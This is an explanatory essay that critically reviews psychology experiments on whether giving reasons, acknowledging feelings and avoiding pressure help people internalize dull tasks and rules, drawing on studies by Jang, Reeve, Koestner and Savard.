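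In an experiment on reading, the effect of pressure changed after a delay. In 1987 Wendy Grolnick and Richard Ryan had fifth-grade children read a text. They told some of the children to expect a graded test, others to expect questions but no test or grade, and others only that they would be asked how interesting and difficult the passage was. According to Deci and colleagues, the children who expected questions or a test memorized more than those who expected neither. Over the next week, however, the children who had expected a grade forgot more, and ended up remembering no more than those who had expected neither. The experiment measured memory for a text, which is different from commitment to a task, but a researcher who tested the children only on the first day would have concluded that pressure did not harm their memory.

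Some non-experimental evidence covers longer periods. Deci and colleagues describe a study by Geoffrey Williams and Deci of medical students whose five-month interviewing course taught that doctors should attend to psychological and social causes of illness as well as biological ones. Students who found the course supportive of their autonomy became more self-regulating in their learning. They also came to endorse its values more strongly, and the change was still there two years later. Nobody assigned the students to a supportive or a controlling course, so those who were already sympathetic to its message may also have found the teaching more supportive.

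Pressing a key when a dot appears differs from following a rule in two ways. First, the students gave up very little by continuing, whereas a ban on phones in class takes away something students want, every day, even when they have a good reason to look. Second, the students could stop during the free-choice period without breaking any rule, which is why the time they spent on the task is a useful measure. A nurse who skips hand disinfection breaks a rule and may harm a patient. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a sentence of explanation can outweigh a real temptation.

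It also matters that the reason came from the experimenter. The students had no obvious way to check it, and they probably had no earlier opinion about searching for dots that the explanation had to change. The benefit it promised, better concentration, was fairly modest and uncontroversial. Parents, employers and governments often have to explain rules to people who have already decided that the rule is pointless, or who distrust whoever is explaining it. Some students may also have gathered from the explanation that the experimenter cared about the task, and carried on to be helpful.

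### What later experiments repeated

Vansteenkiste and colleagues review the experiments that followed but describe none that repeated the dot task with the same three supports and the same free-choice measure. In 2002 Reeve and others used a dull language-learning task and again found that a rationale, given together with sympathy and inviting language, made the work seem more relevant. Vansteenkiste and colleagues say that a 2013 experiment by Savard, Joussemet and others "replicated and extended" both studies. That description is generous, because the 2013 participants were teenage girls with emotional and behavioural problems, who attended a tedious but important workshop on solving problems with other people. The experimenters randomly assigned some of them to a version in which the instructor gave reasons, offered choices and showed empathy. Compared with the control group, those girls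 found the workshop more valuable, felt less frustration and other negative emotion, and thought the instructor more competent.

This is useful support for the general idea in a far more realistic setting than a screen of dots. But these outcomes are feelings and opinions, while the central result of the 1994 experiment was what students did when left alone. The instructor ratings also suggest a simpler explanation for part of the effect: the girls may have liked the instructor who was kind to them and rated the workshop accordingly.

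Researchers have followed up less on the idea that the same persistence can reflect either integration or introjection than on the claim that support helps. Mireille Joussemet, Koestner and two others reported in 2004 that people internalized and integrated uninteresting activities better when they received a package of reasons, acknowledgment, choice and low pressure. Such packages are useful to teachers, but when all the supports are given together, nobody can tell how much the reasons contributed.

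## What makes a reason meaningful, and what it does alone

Researchers have to define a reason before they can measure how much it contributes. Psychologists in this field use the word "rationale" for an explanation of why a task or rule is worth the effort it requires. "Put your phone away because I said so" is phrased as an explanation, but it isn't a rationale because it doesn't tell a student why the rule is worth following.

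### Reasons, incentives and the word "because"

A teacher who announces a test on Friday gives her students a sensible reason to study, but that reason is an incentive, and it disappears if she cancels the test. A rationale doesn't depend on anyone keeping up a reward or a threat. A nurse who disinfects her hands to protect her patients still has that reason when no doctor is checking, because the disinfectant still kills bacteria.

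An appeal to duty, such as "a good nurse should do this", is harder to classify. It mentions no reward, and a nurse who already cares about being good at her job may take it as a reminder of something she values. But it doesn't explain how disinfection helps the patient. She mainly learns that she ought to think less of herself if she skips it, which encourages introjection.

People also respond to the mere form of an explanation. In 1978 Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had experimenters approach people at a university photocopier and ask to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others heard it with a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing because everyone at a photocopier has to make copies. When the favour was small, 60% agreed with no reason, 94% with the real reason and 93% with the empty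 one. When the favour was large, 24% agreed with either no reason or the empty one, and 42% agreed with the real one.

The groups who heard the small request had only about fifteen people each, and letting a stranger use a photocopier has little to do with internalizing a rule. Still, the result suggests that experiments testing whether a rationale's content matters should give some participants an empty reason of about the same length. If the comparison group gets no reason at all, the group that gets one may try harder simply because somebody bothered to explain.

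### Four introductions to a Chinese lesson

In 2002 Johnmarshall Reeve, Hyungshim Jang and two colleagues ran an experiment that compared different kinds of reason. They gave 140 trainee teachers a dull lesson in conversational Chinese. One group got no reason for learning the material, and another heard that there would be a test. A third heard that a good teacher should try hard at it, and the last heard that it would give them a useful skill. The test is an incentive, the remark about good teachers is an appeal to duty, and only the skill is a rationale in the full sense.

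Students who heard about the skill rated the lesson's importance at 4.57 on average, on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.89 for students who got no reason. They rated their self-determination, meaning how freely they felt they were acting, at 4.94, compared with 4.14. The researchers used the two ratings together to measure identification, because someone who has identified with a task should both see its value and do it willingly.

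The introduction a student heard explained 7% of the variation in identification, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26. *We Know This Much is (Meta-Analytically) True* (Ryan, Duineveld and colleagues, 2022), a review of 60 meta-analyses on the theory, gives the average effect in psychology as a correlation of about 0.21. A few sentences of explanation are worth having if their effect is slightly larger than average, though most of the differences between students clearly came from other sources.

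The evidence on effort was weaker. The overall effect of the introductions was marginal (*p* = .06), and in the paper's Study 2 effort did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers based their case for effort mainly on a mediation model, in which the reason increases identification and identification increases effort. Multiplying the estimated strengths of these two steps gives the effect that passes through identification. That effect can be reliably above zero even when the groups do not differ reliably in effort.

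The experiment supports the first step better than the second. The researchers assigned the introductions at random, so if students who heard about the skill identified more with the lesson, the introduction caused the difference. They did not randomly assign how much students identified with the lesson, so its link to effort is only a correlation. A student who hoped to teach in Shanghai would have valued the lesson more than her classmates and also worked harder at it, whatever introduction she heard. The correlations would also fit a different order, in which the reason made students try harder and their effort then made the lesson seem important, as cognitive dissonance theory would suggest.

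Nor did this experiment test a reason by itself, since the remark about a useful skill came with sympathy and inviting language.

### A statistics lesson with a reason attached

Jang (2008), in *Supporting Students’ Motivation, Engagement, and Learning During an Uninteresting Activity*, also tested this idea, with 136 trainee teachers who spent twenty minutes on a six-page text about correlations. Students in a pilot test had rated the text 2.17 out of 7 for interest. Half the trainees first read a page explaining that correlations help teachers to spot relationships the naked eye would miss and to understand research on teaching methods. The others got only general instructions to study the material as they would any college text.

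Earlier studies had relied on students' own reports of how engaged they were. Jang had two observers sit in the corner and score each student's attention, effort and persistence from 1 to 7. The observers did not know which students had read the reason.

| Measure | No reason | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Felt autonomy (1–7) | 4.28 | 4.87 |
| Importance of the lesson (1–7) | 3.89 | 4.66 |
| Engagement, first ten minutes (1–7) | 5.44 | 5.86 |
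| Engagement, last ten minutes (1–7) | 3.70 | 4.72 |
| Conceptual questions right (of 7) | 5.27 | 5.87 |
| Factual questions right (of 7) | 5.70 | 6.07 |

The difference in engagement between the students who were given a reason and those who weren't more than doubled during the lesson. Both groups became less engaged, but the students without a reason did so faster. This is encouraging for anyone who has to explain a tedious rule, because most people can manage a dull task for ten minutes and struggle later.

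The difference in factual scores was not statistically significant, as Jang had predicted, reasoning that people can memorize facts without valuing them. But students who had read the reason still got more factual questions right, an advantage about 60% as large as on the conceptual questions. The result therefore does not establish that the reason helped understanding but not memory.

This experiment did not test a rationale in isolation, although Vansteenkiste and colleagues cite it as if it did. Halfway through the page, students read that "Learning about correlations may not be much fun for some of you" and that their lack of interest was understandable. Jang also kept the whole text free of controlling language. The comparison group did not read the sympathetic statements. Jang acknowledges this and expects that the same reason would fail without the supportive wording, but notes that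 the experiment did not test that. The gains could have come from the reason, the sympathy or both together. A longer, friendlier introduction might even have been enough, since no group read an empty reason of the same length.

Two studies suggest that a reason alone can persuade people that a task is worth doing, but that whether they then do it willingly depends more on how others treat them. According to Jang, the rationale in the 1994 dot experiment made the task seem more important even by itself, but students who heard it in controlling language, with no acknowledgment of their feelings, still felt little autonomy and did not engage much. Erika Patall and three colleagues found something similar in 2013 when they asked high school students what their teachers did. Students who said their teachers gave reasons valued their coursework more, even after the researchers controlled for whether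 the same teachers offered choices, saw things from the students' side and asked for their opinions. These students also felt more autonomous, but that relation disappeared with the same controls. The students were describing their own teachers, so the study can't show cause.

### Did the reason make the lesson more interesting?

Carol Sansone and three colleagues had proposed a different explanation for such results in 1992. They asked people to copy out pages of random letters, and told some of them that doing this regularly was good for their health. Those people varied how they copied the letters more than the others did, and people who used such strategies kept going longer. On Sansone's account, a reason persuades people that they may as well get through a boring task, and they then look for ways to make it bearable, such as turning it into a game, setting themselves a target or doing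 it with friends. They persist because they have made the task less boring, whether or not they value it more.

Jang tested this account against identification. After the lesson, students described anything they had done to make it more interesting, then ticked the strategies they had used on a list of four, such as setting a goal or imagining that they were teaching the material to someone. Students who had read the reason reported more strategies on both measures, ticking an average of 1.35 on the list, against 0.99 for the others.

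Jang then fitted three mediation models to the data. In the first, the reason worked through identification, in the second through interest strategies, and in the third through both. All three fitted about equally well. Jang nevertheless favours identification, partly because of the direct path from the reason to engagement, which represents any effect of the reason that the mediator doesn't explain. This path was 0.19 and not statistically significant in the identification model, and almost the same, 0.22, but significant in the interest model.

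The identification model also leaves more unexplained than Jang suggests. The path from the reason to identification was 0.42 and the path from identification to engagement was 0.33. The effect that passed through identification was therefore:

0.42 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14

This is smaller than the direct path of 0.19, so by these estimates identification accounts for rather less than half of the reason's effect on engagement. Jang treats the direct path as absent because it was not significant, but with 136 students a path of that size could easily be real.

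The model with both routes supports Jang's view better. When identification and interest strategies were both used to predict engagement, the path from identification was 0.32 and the path from strategies only 0.02. But the two correlated at 0.79, so the students who identified with the lesson were mostly the same students who had found ways to make it more interesting. With so much overlap, chance variation in one sample can determine which of the two appears to matter. Also, observers scored engagement during the lesson, but students rated its importance and listed their strategies afterwards, so the supposed causes were measured after the effect.

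Which explanation is right matters for rules, because if reasons worked mainly by getting people to play with a task, they would be less useful for rules that fix exactly what to do. Someone copying random letters can change her handwriting for fun without doing harm, but a nurse who varies how she disinfects her hands may miss part of them. Jang makes the related point that an interest strategy is worthwhile only if the person still does the task as set.

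A future experiment could distinguish the two accounts by giving students a reason that makes a lesson unavoidable but not valuable, such as an upcoming test. If Sansone is right, students should invent as many strategies and work about as hard for a test as for a useful skill. If identification drives effort, they should work harder for the useful skill.

### What 23 experiments add up to

Steingut, Patall and Trimble's *The effect of rationale on motivation and performance outcomes* (2017) is a meta-analysis of 23 experiments that compared giving people a reason with giving them none. Patall also co-wrote the review by Vansteenkiste and colleagues, which summarizes the results as follows.

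| Outcome | Average effect of a reason | When the effect was larger |
|---|---|---|
| Felt autonomy | Medium increase | |
| Value of the task | Medium increase | Dull tasks |
| Engagement | Small increase | Dull tasks; acknowledged feelings; reasons that appealed to people's own goals |
| Performance | Small increase | Reasons that appealed to people's own goals; perhaps also dull tasks and acknowledged feelings |
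| Autonomous motivation | None | Reasons that appealed to people's own goals; perhaps also dull tasks |
| Controlled motivation | None | |
| Feeling close to others | None | |
| Feeling competent | Decrease | |

Reasons helped more with dull tasks than with interesting ones, presumably because someone who already enjoys a task has little need to hear why it is useful. Most rules people need persuading to follow are dull, so this finding supports explaining them.

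People who were given a reason felt more autonomous and valued the task more, but on average their autonomous motivation did not change. Autonomous motivation means doing something out of interest or because one endorses it. Researchers usually measure it by asking people why they are doing the task, but Jang and Reeve inferred identification from ratings of autonomy and importance. Giving a reason promotes internalization by their measure, but by the more direct measure, only the right sort of reason does. This discrepancy may arise partly because different experiments measured different outcomes. Even so, it is a good reason not to treat "the lesson was important" as equivalent to "I did it because it was important".

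The fall in perceived competence is a concern because, according to self-determination theory, people need to feel competent to internalize anything. Few of the experiments measured perceived competence, so the result may not hold up. A plausible explanation is that being told a skill is vital, when you suspect you are bad at it, makes failure matter more without helping you succeed. Elizabeth Canning and Judith Harackiewicz found a similar effect in *Teach It, Don't Preach It* (2015), when they taught students a new mental arithmetic technique. Telling students that the technique was useful harmed the interest and performance of those who lacked confidence.

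"Medium" and "small" are loose terms. Ryan and colleagues note that the traditional standard calls a correlation of 0.30 medium, while newer standards put a medium effect at about 0.20. These correspond to differences between groups of *d* = 0.63 and *d* = 0.41. Vansteenkiste and colleagues give no figures, and they do not discuss publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successful experiments and of researchers to leave failed ones unpublished. With 23 experiments spread over eight outcomes, a few unpublished failures could account for much of a small effect. The effects on engagement and performance are the most vulnerable to this bias, and they are also the closest to what a rule-maker cares about.

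Most of these outcomes were also measured while somebody was present and people were supposed to be working. Jang's students had no free-choice period and studied with two observers in the room. Their engagement shows that a reason can make people work better while others are watching, but the problem in the São Paulo hospital arose when nobody was watching.

### Whose goals the reason concerns

The person who makes a rule and the person who has to follow it may have different reasons to want it. A head teacher may have real reasons to ban phones, such as parents' complaints or an education ministry requirement, that her students don't share. Vansteenkiste and colleagues argue that students who hear that a rule matters to some authority will feel controlled, and may feel that the teacher has not understood them. Steingut, Patall and Trimble's comparison supports this. Reasons connected with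 people's own goals and values did more for engagement, autonomous motivation and performance than reasons that put pressure on them.

In both lessons described above, all the students were training to be teachers, so the experimenters knew one thing they all wanted and could write a reason to match it. Someone explaining a rule to the general public can't count on a shared goal like this. Jang asks whether a reason can motivate people who do not yet value anything in the area, or whether it only connects a new task to something they already care about. If it only makes that connection, there may be no reason that would motivate some people, however well one explains it.

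A person's own goals need not be selfish. In a 2004 experiment, Maarten Vansteenkiste and his colleagues asked people to read about recycling. They told some that the information would help them contribute to the community, some that it would save them money, and some both. People who were given both reasons were less involved in the task and performed worse than those told only about the community. Usefulness therefore doesn't seem to be all that matters, since two benefits should otherwise have worked at least as well as one. Mentioning money may have changed what people thought the reading was for. People who explain rules often give every argument they can think of, but this experiment suggests that adding a weak argument can make a good one less effective.

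Self-determination theory distinguishes goals such as health, personal growth, friendship and helping the community from goals such as wealth, good looks and status, and predicts that reasons based on the first kind will work better. In three experiments published in 2005, children aged 11 and 12, some of them obese, read a text after hearing that it mattered either for their health or for an attractive appearance. The children who heard about health were more involved and more autonomously motivated. They also understood the text better, and still did four weeks later, though they were no better at rote learning. This is one of the few results in the field that lasts beyond the day of the experiment, but it concerns what the children remembered rather than whether they ate differently.

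A reason also has to be specific. In another experiment from 2004, students in a physical education class heard that tae bo, an exercise routine new to them, was "important for their future". They developed more introjected motivation than students who were not told this, but they did not internalize the activity. Perhaps they understood that they ought to care, but not why. If the aim is endorsement and not just effort, a reason this vague may therefore be worse than none.

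Whether distant or immediate benefits work better seems to depend on the person. Canning and Harackiewicz found that students who lacked confidence gained more from hearing how the arithmetic technique would help in everyday life than from hearing about school and careers. A student who doubts her ability may not expect to reach something as distant as a career. But studies of how students think about the future find that those who see a link between today's work and a distant goal are more motivated and get better grades. Those studies are correlational, and confident students may find such links more convincing.

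Researchers have apparently not tested whether a reason has to be new. Vansteenkiste and colleagues suspect that it does, because people may find it irritating to hear an explanation they already know. The gap matters because so many real rules come with familiar reasons. Hospital staff, for example, already know that germs spread on hands, so another poster telling them this probably adds nothing. The experiments mostly show what happens when people hear a reason for the first time, for a task they have never done.

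### Reasons people work out for themselves

One can also ask people to find their own reasons. A student who explains to herself why a lesson matters will naturally choose something she cares about, and nobody is preaching at her. Canning and Harackiewicz found that less confident students benefited from writing down uses for the arithmetic technique, whereas being told about its usefulness had harmed this group. These students did particularly well when they heard some uses and then wrote about their own, perhaps because the supplied examples gave them somewhere to start.

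More recent work has had less impressive results. In Wang's Purdue University doctoral dissertation, *Learning is Not Always Fun, But it is Fine*, college students generated reasons for doing academic work that was uninteresting but required. They identified with the work more, but did not learn significantly more than a control group. In a separate study, Wang found that the quality of students' reasons mattered more than how readily they looked for them. So telling people to think about why a task is useful may not be enough unless they arrive at a good answer.

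People can fail to find a reason, and then the exercise may backfire. Jang points out that a teacher often knows uses for a lesson that a beginner can't see. The problem could be worse for rules, because a rule may guard against something that the people following it have never encountered. A new employee who tries to work out why she must not prop open a fire door, and can think only of draughts, may decide that the rule doesn't apply in summer.

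Several compromises are possible. Hanna Gaspard and her colleagues gave students quotations from other young people about why mathematics was useful to them, and asked the students to respond. Shin, Ranellucci and Roseth (2017), in *Effects of peer and instructor rationales on online students’ motivation and achievement*, randomly assigned 59 undergraduates on an online course to receive a reason from a fellow student, a reason from the instructor or no reason. Reasons from either source increased the students' interest and their sense that the material was useful. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two sources, but it suggests that a reason can help even when it comes from someone in authority.

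### Reasons that are not true

Some of the reasons in these experiments were false or at best doubtful. Sansone's participants were told that copying random letters would improve their health, and there is no good reason to think it does. Jang's reason was far more honest, since correlations do help teachers understand research. But even Jang chose the wording by testing whether students found it convincing, which is a different aim from telling them the truth. The students rated it 5.78 out of 7.

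Identification depends on seeing a task's value. A person who copies letters because she mistakenly believes it is good for her health has not seen the task's value, but on a questionnaire about importance and autonomy she would look the same as someone who had understood a good reason. The experiments therefore show that plausible reasons change how people feel about a task, but not that people can tell good reasons from bad ones or that good ones work better.

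The difference should appear later, when people have had time to find out that a reason is false. A child whose parents tell her not to swim after lunch because she could get cramp may follow the rule willingly until she sees her friends swim straight after eating. She then has no reason to follow it, and some reason to doubt her parents' next explanation. Jang asks what makes people regard some reasons as "bogus, empty, or even manipulative", but leaves the question to later research. Jang's students learned what the study was about only after they filled in every questionnaire. An experimenter could instead tell some participants halfway through that the reason was untrue, leave them alone with the task and see whether they continue.

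## Acknowledging feelings and avoiding pressure

A teacher's explanation can persuade a student that a phone ban is sensible, but she may still resent it because she wants to read her messages. According to self-determination theory, the teacher should therefore also acknowledge how the student feels about the rule and avoid pressuring her into following it.

### Admitting that a rule is a nuisance

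Acknowledging someone's feelings about a rule means saying that the rule is tedious, or that following it means giving something up, while keeping it in force. For example, a teacher might show that she finds a student's annoyance reasonable by saying, "It's annoying to leave a message unanswered for an hour. Phones stay in bags until the bell."

If the teacher said "You're right, it's a silly rule", she would be agreeing with the student's opinion of the ban, which would undercut any reason she gave for it. Sympathy is something the teacher feels, whether or not she says so, and she can acknowledge the student's annoyance without sharing it. If she said "All right, just this once", she would be giving permission and suspending the rule.

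People most often confuse acknowledgment with permission. Joussemet, Landry and Koestner (2008), in *A Self-Determination Theory Perspective on Parenting*, distinguish support for a child's autonomy from both permissiveness and pushing the child to be independent. Grolnick and Pomerantz (2009) likewise want psychologists to call parental guidance "structure" rather than a form of control. Structure means clear expectations and consistent consequences, and its opposite is permissiveness. The opposite of autonomy support is pressure, such as threats or guilt. A parent can therefore be strict and supportive, or lax and controlling, like a father who sets no bedtime but sulks whenever his daughter stays up late.

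Much of this comes from the child psychologist Haim Ginott, who wrote in 1959 about setting limits empathically and impersonally. An impersonal limit describes what the situation requires, as in "paint stays on the paper", while a personal one expresses the adult's will, as in "I told you to stop that". Ginott based his advice on clinical work with children, and psychologists first tested it in an experiment twenty-five years later.

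### Rules for a painting session

Koestner, Ryan and colleagues (1984), in *Setting Limits on Children's Behavior*, had about forty first and second graders paint pictures. Some heard no rules about tidiness. The rest all had to follow the same rules: paint only on the small sheet of paper, keep the larger sheet around it clean, and wash and wipe the brush before changing colours.

The experimenters introduced these rules in two ways. In the controlling version, they told children that they would "have to" follow the rules, and that they should be good boys or girls and not make a mess. In the version Koestner and colleagues called informational, they said that slopping paint around can be fun, but that the room and materials had to stay nice for the other children. They also acknowledged that some children don't like to be neat all the time, but said that now was a time to be neat.

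In a free-choice period afterwards, children who had heard the controlling version of the rules painted less than those who had heard the informational version. They had also enjoyed the painting less, and adult judges rated their pictures as less creative and less well made. Children who had heard the informational version stayed about as interested in painting as children who had heard no rules. The harm apparently came mostly from the pressure rather than the limits themselves.

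This experiment is closer to real life than searching a screen for dots, because the rules took away something that children enjoy. But its best-known results concern painting rather than tidiness. A child who loved the session and slopped paint everywhere as soon as the experimenter left would count as a success on the free-choice measure. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an adult can impose rules on an enjoyable activity without spoiling it, but much weaker evidence that the children internalized the rules. The state of the larger sheet after each child had painted alone would be better evidence of internalization.

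The two versions also differed in several ways at once. The informational version acknowledged feelings and gave a reason, while the controlling version tied the child's goodness to keeping clean, which encourages introjection. With about fifteen children in each group, the experiment couldn't rule out a moderate difference between the informational rules and no rules.

### How people hear a limit

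Deci and Ryan (1987) argue in *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior* that anything that prompts or regulates what people do can either support their autonomy or pressure them towards a particular outcome. Most researchers in this field still use this explanation. It applies to single events, such as a deadline, to the general atmosphere of a classroom, and to the pressure people put on themselves.

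A child can hear the rule about washing the brush as information about painting, because a dirty brush turns yellow into brown. If an adult adds "you must" and "be good", the child also learns that the adult is judging her, and she may attend to that instead of the colours. Under pressure she no longer feels that she is acting willingly, which frustrates her need for autonomy. She may then give in and resent it, or defy the adult.

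On this account, a rule's effect depends on how the child hears it, and that depends on more than the wording. She may hear "Please wash your brush" as plain information from a teacher she trusts and as a reproach from one she doesn't. This is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to disprove, because if gentle wording fails in an experiment, a defender can always say that the participants heard it as pressure. To prevent this, researchers have to measure how people heard the request separately from what they did next.

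Acknowledgment might also work for reasons unrelated to autonomy. Someone who admits a rule's drawbacks may seem more honest, so people believe the reason that follows. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis found that messages that raise an objection and answer it are more persuasive than one-sided messages, while those that raise one without answering it are slightly less persuasive. If rules work the same way, "I know this is tedious" will help when a good reason follows it and could do harm without one.

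The idea that pressure leads to defiance has a separate history. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who believe they are free to do something become motivated to restore that freedom when it is threatened. People in this state, which he called reactance, may want the forbidden thing more, do it anyway or get angry with whoever forbade it. In one early experiment, Brehm and his colleagues had students rate some records and told them that they could later choose one to keep. Students tended to like the record they had ranked third better after it turned out to be unavailable.

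In 1976, James Pennebaker and Deborah Sanders tested the effect of pressure on compliance with a real rule. They put up signs in college toilets against writing on the walls. Some signs forbade it in absolute terms and others asked politely, and each carried the name of either the head of the campus police or a junior official. People wrote most on the signs that combined the harsh wording with the senior official's name. The study measured rule-breaking where nobody was watching, and none of the signs gave reasons or acknowledged people's feelings, so neither could explain the difference. But a stern sign from the head of the campus police is unusually tempting to write on, and a handful of people could have produced the whole result.

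Reactance and a frustrated need for autonomy lead to similar behaviour, but the two theories make different predictions. In Brehm's theory, reactance requires a freedom that the person thought they had. An employee told on her first morning that phones stay in lockers is not yet used to having hers at her desk, so she should feel little reactance. Deci and Ryan would still expect a bullying tone to put her off the rule. They would also expect someone who endorses a rule to give up a freedom without feeling thwarted.

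It also matters whether a restriction seems final. Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons reported in 2012 that people who heard that a lower speed limit was definitely coming viewed it more favourably than a comparison group did. People who heard that it would probably come, but might not, viewed it less favourably. The researchers attributed this to a tendency to accept restrictions that can't be changed but resist those that still might be. These opinions about a law described on paper are limited evidence, but they suggest a risk in acknowledging feelings badly. A teacher who says "I know you all hate this" in a way that makes the ban sound negotiable could meet more resistance than one who says nothing. Neither study measured frustration and defiance together, but a later study of pandemic rules did.

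### Girls in care and children with a dull task

*The Benefits of Autonomy Support for Adolescents* (Savard, Joussemet and colleagues, 2013) reports the workshop experiment mentioned earlier, which tested autonomy support with troubled teenagers. Adults who look after such teenagers often believe that only firm control works with them. The 29 girls who took part were aged 13 to 17, lived in a residential centre near Montreal and had received social services for three years on average.

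In the one-hour workshop, the girls discussed a story in which a boy called Luc steals his best friend's new iPod. As a group, they followed a fixed series of steps to find a fair solution, and then each girl applied the same steps to a second story. A member of the centres' staff had said that girls there disliked this workshop because it was like learning a recipe.

In the supportive version, the instructor explained that practising on invented quarrels would make real ones easier to solve. She admitted that the method was new and "might seem like a lot of steps to learn", and she let the girls answer the questions on the second story in any order. In the other version, the instructor did none of this and talked as staff at such centres usually do, with phrases such as "what you have to do is" and "please be quiet", but without threats or attempts to make anyone feel guilty. Savard and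 colleagues' choice of comparison is a strength, because ordinary instruction is what support would replace in practice. Koestner and colleagues had compared support with deliberate pressure.

| Average rating (1–7) | Ordinary version | Supportive version | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the workshop | 3.40 | 5.05 | Yes |
| Liking for the workshop | 3.19 | 4.79 | Yes |
| Negative feelings | 3.37 | 1.82 | Yes |
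| Instructor's competence | 3.71 | 5.59 | Yes |
| Positive feelings | 3.64 | 4.54 | No |
| Felt autonomy | 4.81 | 5.34 | No |

The autonomy result is awkward for self-determination theory, which holds that support works by satisfying the need for autonomy. Savard and colleagues suggest that "feeling free" may be a subtle experience that these girls found hard to notice. They also consider that the supportive version may have worked mainly by reducing unpleasant feelings or building trust in the instructor, rather than through autonomy. They cite a 2008 study by Edmunds, Ntoumanis and Duda, in which a supportive style in exercise classes improved motivation without significantly changing how far people's needs were satisfied.

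The experiment was too small to test the mechanism, though. With 17 girls in one condition and 12 in the other, a difference had to reach about *d* = 0.77 to be significant. The difference in felt autonomy was about *d* = 0.40, and the true difference could plausibly be anything from half a point in the wrong direction to one and a half points in the right one. The significant effects range from *d* = 0.95 to *d* = 1.28, which is very large for a change in how somebody introduces a workshop. The true effects are probably smaller, because a study this small can only detect effects that look large.

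The girls also took the workshop in eight small groups, and every girl in a group got the same version, so one cheerful or quarrelsome group could have shifted the averages. When Savard and colleagues accounted for the grouping, the effects on value and negative feelings remained significant, the effect on the instructor's competence was borderline, and the effect on liking was no longer significant.

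Another problem with treating the rise in value as internalization is that the girls' ratings of the workshop's value correlated 0.90 with their ratings of how much they liked it. At that level the two questionnaires measure almost the same thing. A girl could rate the workshop's value highly because she had come to see why the steps mattered, or just because she had a nicer hour than she expected. No one knows whether the girls used the steps in their next argument, either. Savard and colleagues suggest that future researchers could at least have someone grade the workbooks without knowing which version of the workshop each girl had attended.

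In 2004, Joussemet, Koestner and two others ran two larger studies with ordinary schoolchildren, comparing autonomy support with rewards on a tedious task. According to Savard and colleagues' summary, the supported children felt better, valued the task more and regulated themselves in a more self-determined way. Support helped children with poor self-control, as rated by their teachers, as much as it helped the others, which counts against the belief that difficult children need a firmer hand. They mention no gain in how much of the task the children did. As with the girls in Montreal, the reported benefits were in how the children felt about the work and why they did it.

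### Choice where the rule leaves none

Autonomy support usually includes some choice as well, which is easy to offer for many tasks. *Parenting and Family*, a summary of research on the theory, recommends letting children decide some things about how they do what a parent has asked. But rules often leave nothing important to choose. A nurse can't choose whether to disinfect her hands or which parts of them to cover, and a choice of dispenser would be too trivial to count as autonomy.

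Offering choices can also backfire. Savard and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment by Boggiano and others in which college students saw an instructor as less competent when the instructor offered them choices. Perhaps the students expected a teacher to know what they should do.

Reeve, Nix and Hamm (2003) asked whether people need a sense of choice to feel self-determined. Their *Testing Models of the Experience of Self-Determination* separates three experiences that psychologists had tended to lump together: volition, or doing something willingly and without feeling pressed; an internal sense of cause, the feeling that the action starts with oneself; and perceived choice, the feeling of having options. Participants worked on puzzles and rated all three, and the researchers compared statistical models of how the ratings fitted together. In the model that fitted best, volition and an internal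 sense of cause marked self-determination, but perceived choice did not. Letting people pick from a menu of puzzles did little for their self-determination, while a continuing say in how they went about the work did more.

The participants were solving interesting puzzles, and nobody was making them obey anything, so this finding may not extend to rules. If it does, people can follow a rule autonomously even when it allows no exceptions, which is encouraging for anyone who has to enforce one. An example can at least help us think through whether it does.

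Suppose a hospital forbids surgeons to close a wound until the nurses have accounted for every sponge. A surgeon who once had to reopen a patient to retrieve a sponge thinks the rule is excellent. She has no options, so her perceived choice is low. But she waits for the count willingly and would ask for it if the hospital dropped the rule, so her volition is high and the cause of her waiting is at least partly internal. By Reeve, Nix and Hamm's criteria she is self-determined, which seems right.

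Suppose she is at the end of a nine-hour operation, exhausted and sure that nothing is missing. She would close the wound at once, but the rule makes her wait. If asked then, she would say she felt pressured by the hospital, but the next day she would say she wants the rule to bind her precisely because of evenings like that one. Binding rules are most useful at such moments, yet it is unclear whether she is acting autonomously under Deci and Ryan's definition, which requires that she both endorse the rule and follow it willingly.

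Even the easier version of the case is hard to measure with a questionnaire. The autonomy scale that Savard and colleagues used includes feeling free to be oneself, which a willing rule-follower could report. But agreeing that "I felt I had to do what I was told" lowers the score, and feeling that one had choices raises it. The surgeon would lose points on both, however strongly she believed in the count. This may be another reason the girls' autonomy scores moved so little, since they were told what to do in both versions of the workshop.

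### Is gentle wording a subtler form of control?

When a girl in the ordinary workshop kept talking, the instructor could warn her that she would have to sit elsewhere, and then move her. In the supportive workshop, the instructor could say that it must be hard to stay silent beside a friend, and that the girl could choose to move if it was too difficult. The script then continues, "I see you chose to sit elsewhere." The girl moves in both cases, and a critic could say that the supportive instructor made the decision and credited the girl with it, which is harder to resent or argue with than an order. The instructor had even learned responses in advance so that she could react immediately in the right style.

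Defenders of the theory reply that such wording doesn't count as support. Savard and colleagues follow Brian Barber in defining psychological control as practices that "constrain, invalidate and manipulate others", so manipulation counts as control however kindly someone does it. On this view, the person asking has to take the other's perspective seriously, and a phrase that only imitates this will eventually come across as pressure.

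Some evidence suggests that people respond to the difference between real and nominal freedom. In 2006 Arlen Moller, Deci and Ryan let some participants choose freely and let others choose while pushing them towards one option. Those who had chosen freely persisted longer or performed better on a later task. The researchers interpreted this to mean that a pressured choice uses up mental energy. Large replications have since found little support for the energy theory, so the experiments are weaker evidence than they once seemed.

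The reply also risks becoming true by definition. If gentle wording counts as support when it works and as control when it manipulates, no result could show that autonomy support is manipulative. Telling support from control requires a test that doesn't depend on the outcome. Mageau (2023), in *Autonomy support across domains of socialization*, notes that studies vary in what they count as autonomy support, but finds that the behaviours are all empathic and informative and encourage active participation. Anyone can learn to sound empathic, but participation is more demanding because the person who has to follow the rule must be able to object and sometimes get it changed.

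Acknowledging feelings and offering choice can also be judged by their honesty, and acknowledgment does better on this criterion. "This is tedious, and you still have to do it" can be true, and it doesn't hide who is in charge. "You can choose to sit elsewhere" is misleading if the girl will have to move anyway. The instructor could have said, "It's hard to be quiet next to a friend, but if you keep talking I'll have to move you." This acknowledges her feelings without pretending that she can choose whether to move. None of these experiments compared the two wordings, so we don't know whether the pretence adds anything.
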